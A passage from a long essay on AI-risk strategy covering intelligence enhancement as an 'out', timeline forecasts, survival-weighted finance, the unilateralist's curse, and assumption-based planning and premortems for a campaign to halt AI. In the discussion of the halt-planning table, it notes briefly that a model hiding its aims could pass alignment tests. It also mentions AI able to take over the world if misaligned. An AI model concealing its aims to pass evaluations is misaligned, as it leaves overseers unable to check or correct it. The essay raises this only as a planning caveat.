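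2. Hardly anyone works on the problem. He asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third to speed up the enhancement of human intelligence. Each funder may sensibly prefer something faster, but when all of them do, the whole field neglects one of its few hopes.
3. A halt is a top priority, but people need something to do with the time. Without progress towards a lasting solution, they are bailing out a boat without repairing the hull.
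4. If AI really is five years away, there is little anyone can do unless alignment is easy, and he thinks it is extremely hard. He compares it to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon.
5. Outs are scarce, and this is one of them, so people should bring it forward.

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 40 years is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%, and after 50 years it is 7.7%. Finding an out in 40 years instead of 50 therefore raises the chance of survival by 5.2 percentage points. With a yearly chance of 10%, which gives a median arrival time of less than seven years, the gain is still about 1 point. If this is the only out, finding it a year sooner is worth as much as making a halt last a year longer, because either removes one year of danger.

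The sums are correct, but they assume that the out works and that the effort brings it forward by a decade. Suppose enhanced people have a 20% chance of finding an answer, and a project brings them forward by one year, from 50 years away to 49. At a yearly risk of 5%, the project adds 0.08 percentage points to the chance of success. At 10%, it adds only 0.01. The project could still be a good use of a few people's time if hardly anyone else is working on it, but that depends on how much a few people can speed up an entire field of biology.

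The LessWrong moderator who recommended the post to the whole site expected AI sooner than TsviBT did, but he thought the argument should persuade even people who are fairly confident of short timelines, unless they believe that people can still do something meaningful about AI that is about to arrive. Someone with Hobbhahn's outlook does believe this, so the argument need not persuade them.

Other readers had doubts about whether the out would work.

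- **Time.** A commenter on *New cause area*, an earlier post with the same argument, noted that an enhanced child born today would not do research for 20 to 25 years.
- **The evidence on timelines.** One reader pointed out that TsviBT had made his main case against short timelines in 2023 and 2025, and listed the advances since. He answered that he had never doubted that AI would learn to prove theorems or break into computers. His doubts concern the ability to generate new ideas.
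- **Motives.** Very intelligent people have also made AI more powerful, so more of them might speed up the danger. TsviBT thinks humanity needs both wisdom and intelligence, and admits that he hasn't fully thought the risk through.
- **Obstacles and ethics.** Several commenters doubted that short timelines were what held the research back, since laws and public hostility do too. Others raised consent, the history of eugenics and unknown side effects. He replied that he wants parents to choose, whereas eugenicists wanted to impose their own idea of good traits on everyone.

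He also said that society should mostly judge reprogenetics without considering AI, partly because doing otherwise would treat children as instruments. This weakens the plan as an out, since it would have to win support by preventing disease, but it makes the plan less dangerous if the argument about AI is wrong. One supporter said that even if the work finishes too late, it would be "more dignified to die having started", though that mattered less to them than playing to outs.

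### What the latest forecasts change

The most recent forecasts differ by twenty years, partly because they describe different events. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people submit and update predictions, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast AGI under a demanding definition, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Ord also reports the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario.

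| Who | What they are forecasting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Automation of AI research | March 2031 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in mainly non-physical jobs, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

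The medians don't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but he gives about a 10% chance that this kind of AI will come after 2050. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He says a policymaker who understood these distributions would conclude that the forecasters have no idea when it will come, and he thinks that is a better summary than any single year.

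Metaculus's date implies a yearly chance of roughly 11%, close to TsviBT's aggressive case, where finding an out ten years earlier is worth about 1 point. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, which together with their median implies a yearly chance of about 2%. At that rate, the same ten years would be worth about 8 points. The choice of forecast therefore changes the value of a slow out by a factor of eight, but the chance that enhanced people would find an answer is at least as uncertain.

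Recent events support the earlier dates. The institute says results on recent tests suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. All the forecasts in the table predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's September pause in training, so it is hard to tell whether updated forecasts would be earlier or later.

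Somebody who thinks the worlds where AI comes soon can still be saved should respond to these forecasts by doing more work that pays off within a few years. A pessimist who thinks those worlds are lost has no such reason to switch, because shorter timelines make slow projects less valuable without making fast ones more valuable. A successful halt would make the forecasts less relevant, because it would give slow projects the decades they need.

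### Planning a life around survival

The same reasoning applies to money, children and gardens. In *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, from spring 2026, a former MIRI employee expects an AI race to end disastrously but plans for the minority of futures in which it doesn't. The writer and their spouse sold their OpenAI shares in 2025. The writer reasoned that if they are still alive to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares will probably have become worthless for one reason or another.

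Suppose someone has a 20% chance of being alive in 2040. Shares in an AI company would be worth $5,000 in the futures that end in catastrophe and $100 in the ones that don't, while bonds would be worth $2,000 in either. The shares are worth $4,020 on average, about twice as much as the bonds. But only survivors can spend money in 2040, so to their owner the shares are worth 0.2 × $100 = $20 and the bonds are worth 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. Someone who intends to spend the money in 2030 might do better to keep the shares.

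The writer has also planted two avocado trees, which usually take about ten years to bear fruit, and concludes that "even doomers should plant some trees". They have been playing a lot of video games too, which puzzled one reader. The explanation was that the benefit of cleaning up a park depends on how many people will visit it, so if the future is less likely to exist, it makes sense to enjoy more now. This reasoning holds for parks but not for alignment research, whose value depends on how much it changes the chance of survival. The writer makes this distinction, and joined a protest against the AI race.

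Another reader asked about betting on catastrophe in prediction markets. The writer thought this hardly works, because nobody can collect their winnings if the catastrophe happens, and people who want to spend money now and repay it if they survive are probably unreliable borrowers. Somebody else argued that people should still have children, because many clever people had wrongly expected atomic weapons to end civilisation soon, and because today's children might be the ones who solve alignment if AI is delayed. The writer thought this was true for most people.

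One reader asked whether saving for retirement didn't still make sense. The writer answered that MIRI offers its staff no retirement plan, at first because AI might make everybody rich and later because it might kill everybody. A 40% chance of living to retirement makes a dollar saved worth 40% of its usual value, which is a reason to save less. It justifies saving nothing, as Soares does, only if the survivors won't need the money. They may well need it if humanity survives because governments stopped AI, since no superintelligence would then make everybody rich.

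## What safeguards keep a bet on an out from doing harm?

Planting an avocado tree in the hope of surviving does no damage if the hope fails. But a public campaign or a research programme can hurt other people's chances, and the people who run it may never find out that it did. Plan X did this kind of harm when its publicity made governments less willing to stop.

### A hundred people with a hundred outs

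A Magic player makes every decision for their side. One of Ladish's commenters imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership all playing to their outs, and expected them to do many unconnected and often conflicting things.

Two plans can undermine each other even if each group correctly estimates what its own plan would do alone. Suppose one group persuades AI companies to adopt voluntary safety standards, while another tries to turn the public against those companies. Either plan alone would raise the chance of survival by 1 percentage point. If both go ahead, the companies stop talking to the first group, politicians cite the voluntary standards as a reason to ignore the second, and the two plans together add only 0.4 points. The groups would have done better to pick one plan at random. To see the conflict in time, each group has to know what the other intends and account for it when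 estimating its own plan's effect.

Some plans are harmful whatever anyone else does. Joe Collman, who had warned about unnoticed outs, gave the example of buying time. Many people would see a long delay as an out, and it is easy to think of bad ways to get one. Some of those would look rational to someone who assumed there was no other way to survive.

Ladish expected readers to ask whether he was encouraging crazy or violent schemes. He answered that playing to your outs "doesn't give you license to execute bad plans", and that most such schemes are stupid and unlikely to work. When a reader wanted more emphasis on ethics, he conceded that "dignity" was the better word for discouraging unethical acts. He was also a little frustrated, because it felt to him like writing about standing up to bullies and having to add that you shouldn't murder them.

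Another commenter thought Ladish had answered the wrong question. If every plan has a tiny chance of success, it doesn't help to know that most violent plans are bad, because the plan with the best chance might still be violent. This is a fair criticism, but a violent plan with a tiny chance of success still does its damage when it fails, which is nearly always. That damage is a reason to reject the plan even if it has the best odds.

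One reader suggested the simpler rule of not getting too clever. The reader thought people should promote alignment research, persuade their friends and volunteer for existing projects rather than run a psychological campaign against OpenAI, which would end up hurting their own side. The rule would exclude some good ideas, but open and simple work is the least likely to conflict with what others are doing.

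### Why the most hopeful group acts

Even careful, well-meaning groups will do harm too often if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each start a project that affects everybody. All of them want to start it only if it serves the common good, but none knows its true value, *V*\*. Each makes an estimate, *V*\* + *d*, where *d* is a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the project is really harmful and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them starts it is

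1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With five groups and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty groups it is 88%.

The group whose error most favours acting decides for everyone, even though nobody in this example is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

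The formula holds only if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because pessimists read many of the same essays and talk to one another. If the five groups always made the same mistake, the chance that anyone acted would fall from 41% to 10%, but whenever one acted, all five would, and none of them would object.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is for groups to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This doesn't always work, because the groups may not know about each other, or the information may be dangerous to spread.

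Another safeguard is for each group to discount its own estimate by asking what the project is probably worth if everybody else who considered it decided against it. In one version of the model, projects are as likely to be good as bad, people's errors are about as large as the differences between projects, and estimates are measured in standard deviations of the errors. Someone who alone can act should then go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, more than 1.

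People who can't discount so precisely can defer to the group, either by following existing laws and customs or by holding a vote. If the five groups vote, a harmful plan goes ahead only when at least three of them make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.9% of the time instead of 41%. Groups that can't meet can each imagine how the vote would go. Nobody has to change their mind about the plan, so the proposed slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists similarly agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

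The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, in which case a vote among those who can act would leave out many of them. For example, five organisations that all exist to stop AI would be a poor group to vote on a drastic plan to stop it.

### When the lone dissenter is right

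Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless America's military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so he would have lost a vote. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. Even if the unilateralist's curse has done good on balance, that may be only because people were too obedient for other reasons.

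*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further, because loyalty, fear of punishment and the risk of losing funding already discourage people from acting on unusual ideas. It recommends that opponents of a plan argue about the specific harm the plan would do.

Majority voting stops plans that most groups recognize as harmful, but by the same arithmetic it can also block good ones. Suppose a plan is good, but each of the five groups has only a 30% chance of recognizing that. The plan goes ahead 83% of the time if any group may act alone, but 16% of the time if it needs a majority.

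Whether it is worse to start a bad plan or to drop a good one depends on whether later checks would catch the bad one. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society hasn't built such checks, as with small risks of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

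A mathematician with an unpopular idea about alignment doesn't need anyone's permission to work on it, since other researchers can check the result and little happens if it is wrong. Publishing a technique that might also make AI more capable is riskier to do alone, because nobody can take it back. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that people "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". They should form their views separately, because agreement among people who reasoned independently is stronger evidence, and then combine those views before doing anything important.

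The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project. If every signatory has to ratify a treaty, the government with the lowest opinion of it decides whether it takes effect. If five governments each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the chance that at least one does is again 41%. People who want a halt should therefore expect good agreements to fail too often and somebody to try a drastic substitute too often.

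### Writing down what a plan rests on

Talking to other groups doesn't help much if they share the same mistaken assumption. A group may have trouble noticing a mistaken assumption in its own plan, because people who work as though something were true tend to find it more believable.

Researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, developed a method for making such assumptions explicit while helping the US Army plan 25 to 30 years ahead. The end of the Cold War had made it risky to plan for a single future based on current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method, which starts from an existing plan and has five steps.

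1. **List the assumptions.** An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan relies on. Organisations rarely write all of theirs down.
2. **Find the ones that matter and could fail.** An assumption is load-bearing if the planners would have to change the plan significantly without it. It is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it false within the period of the plan. The event doesn't have to be likely. The Army had assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and few planners would have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the likeliest reason for that to change.
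3. **Choose signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption getting weaker or stronger. It should be hard to misread and hard to fake.
4. **Define shaping actions.** These are things to do now to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if the planners would prefer that.
5. **Define hedging actions.** These prepare for the assumption's failure. To find them, planners describe a world where it has already failed and work out what they would wish they had done.

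Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* explains the last two steps with a plan for a romantic dinner. If your car has been giving you trouble, having it repaired is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

The oil company Shell used signposts when considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet market share to 35%. Shell's planners thought the limit might be dropped if the Soviet Union opened up to the West, so they identified people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Agenbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

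Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented, but he reports that it typically uncovers one or two dangerous assumptions that planners hadn't noticed. In late 2000, a manufacturer's planners realised that they had been counting on the economic boom to continue, and the market fell before they had finished considering the alternatives. Dewar developed the method himself and had no comparison group, so his accounts show that it can find hidden assumptions but not that the resulting plans do better.

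### A halt, one assumption at a time

The table applies the method to a campaign for a halt. Its signposts and actions are illustrative, and a real campaign would need to add dates and numbers.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China will negotiate limits on AI | They hold two rounds of their new dialogue without discussing any limit | Draft terms that both could accept, and brief officials in both countries | Keep a treaty text ready for a crisis that changes their minds |
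| Inspectors can catch a government or company that cheats | Someone trains a leading model with too few chips, or chips too widely scattered, for the proposed rules to detect | Pay for work on equipment that monitors chips | Draft rules that also cover research and the use of AI |
| The halt will last until somebody solves alignment | Negotiators set an early end date and provide no money for research | Ask for research funding in the treaty | Support some research that could pay off within a few years |
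| Nothing except a halt can work | An alignment method correctly predicts how several stronger models behave, and independent testers confirm it | Help people who are looking for other routes | Avoid tactics that drive researchers out of technical work |

The assumption in the last row is the one Collman worried about. Anyone who favours a halt should be glad if it fails, so the shaping action is meant to make it fail. Acting on this row also protects other people's outs.

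The signpost in that row is the hardest to trust, since a company may exaggerate its results and a model that hides its aims could pass the tests. Others are easy to misread. Dewar and colleagues conclude that even several peacekeeping missions would not be an unambiguous sign that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Similarly, one failed summit wouldn't show that Washington and Beijing will never negotiate. Campaigners should therefore decide in advance how much evidence would change their minds, and have someone whose salary doesn't depend on the campaign watch for it.

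A campaign can't do everything in the table at once. Dewar and colleagues ask whether planners will have enough warning of an assumption's failure for an action to take effect. If so, they can wait for the signpost. If not, and the action wouldn't work quickly once the assumption had failed, they should consider starting now. Chip-monitoring equipment could take years to design, and a frightening incident could make governments want it suddenly, so the design work can't wait. A campaign can brief a presidential candidate's supporters later, because the election date is known.

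Starting from assumptions also keeps the number of futures manageable. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, describes a study that listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future, with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The table yields only four, one for each assumption that might fail. But planners may miss a future that breaks an assumption they didn't think to list. Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders and telling them it contains every assumption the planners could think of, which encourages them to point out obvious omissions.

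Signposts can change a decision only if the planner has an alternative. Someone who is certain that a halt is the only out will keep campaigning after every disappointment, like a Magic player with one card left to hope for. That is reasonable if a halt really is the only out, so they should examine the last row first.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein recommends a quicker check, the premortem. Team members assume that the project they are planning has just failed, then think of plausible reasons why. This makes it easier for people with doubts to speak up before the work starts.

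*The premortem* summarises a test that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins published in 2010. They asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, in one of five conditions. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. All the students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

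The likely reason is the effect seen in the firefighter experiment. A premortem makes people explain failure, so they find failure easier to believe. This helps if they were overconfident, but it should also lower confidence in a good plan. The students never found out whether the flu plan worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether their judgment improved. Their confidence may have risen later because they had fixed the plan's faults, or only because they had lost more confidence to begin with.

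A better test would have people carry out their plans. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis, describes such a test. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets completed six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military check for the rest. AI campaigners could run a similar test on small projects that finish within weeks. Good results would not show that premortems work for a treaty campaign, which nobody can run several times.

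People playing to an out already expect to fail, probably because the out won't come, so they will learn more from a premortem if they imagine that the plan failed and left everybody worse off. In the case of a halt, officials might have taken the warnings as a reason to build powerful AI before anyone else, as Yudkowsky feared in 2021. Governments might have signed a treaty and moved the work into secret military laboratories. Or campaigners might have predicted a disaster by a certain year and lost the public's attention when it didn't happen. Planners could guard against these outcomes by not describing AI as a weapon that wins wars, insisting on inspections of military sites, and not giving dates.

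Pessimists who explain only how other people's plans will fail can expect to become surer that only their own plan can work, whatever the evidence. To help correct this, they should sometimes also imagine that a plan they rejected succeeded, and explain how.

When Magic players are ahead, they can ask a similar question, "how do I lose?" If your army will win in two turns and your opponent has no creatures, their only hope may be a card like End Hostilities, which destroys all creatures in play, so you keep a few in your hand. Face to Face Games, a Magic strategy site, notes that players spend much more time discussing how to win than how to reduce their chance of losing, although the second question can lead to different moves. Pessimists about AI believe they are behind, so they have little reason to ask how they could lose. But if they have overestimated the danger, humanity could still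 lose because of a drastic plan they adopted when everything seemed lost.
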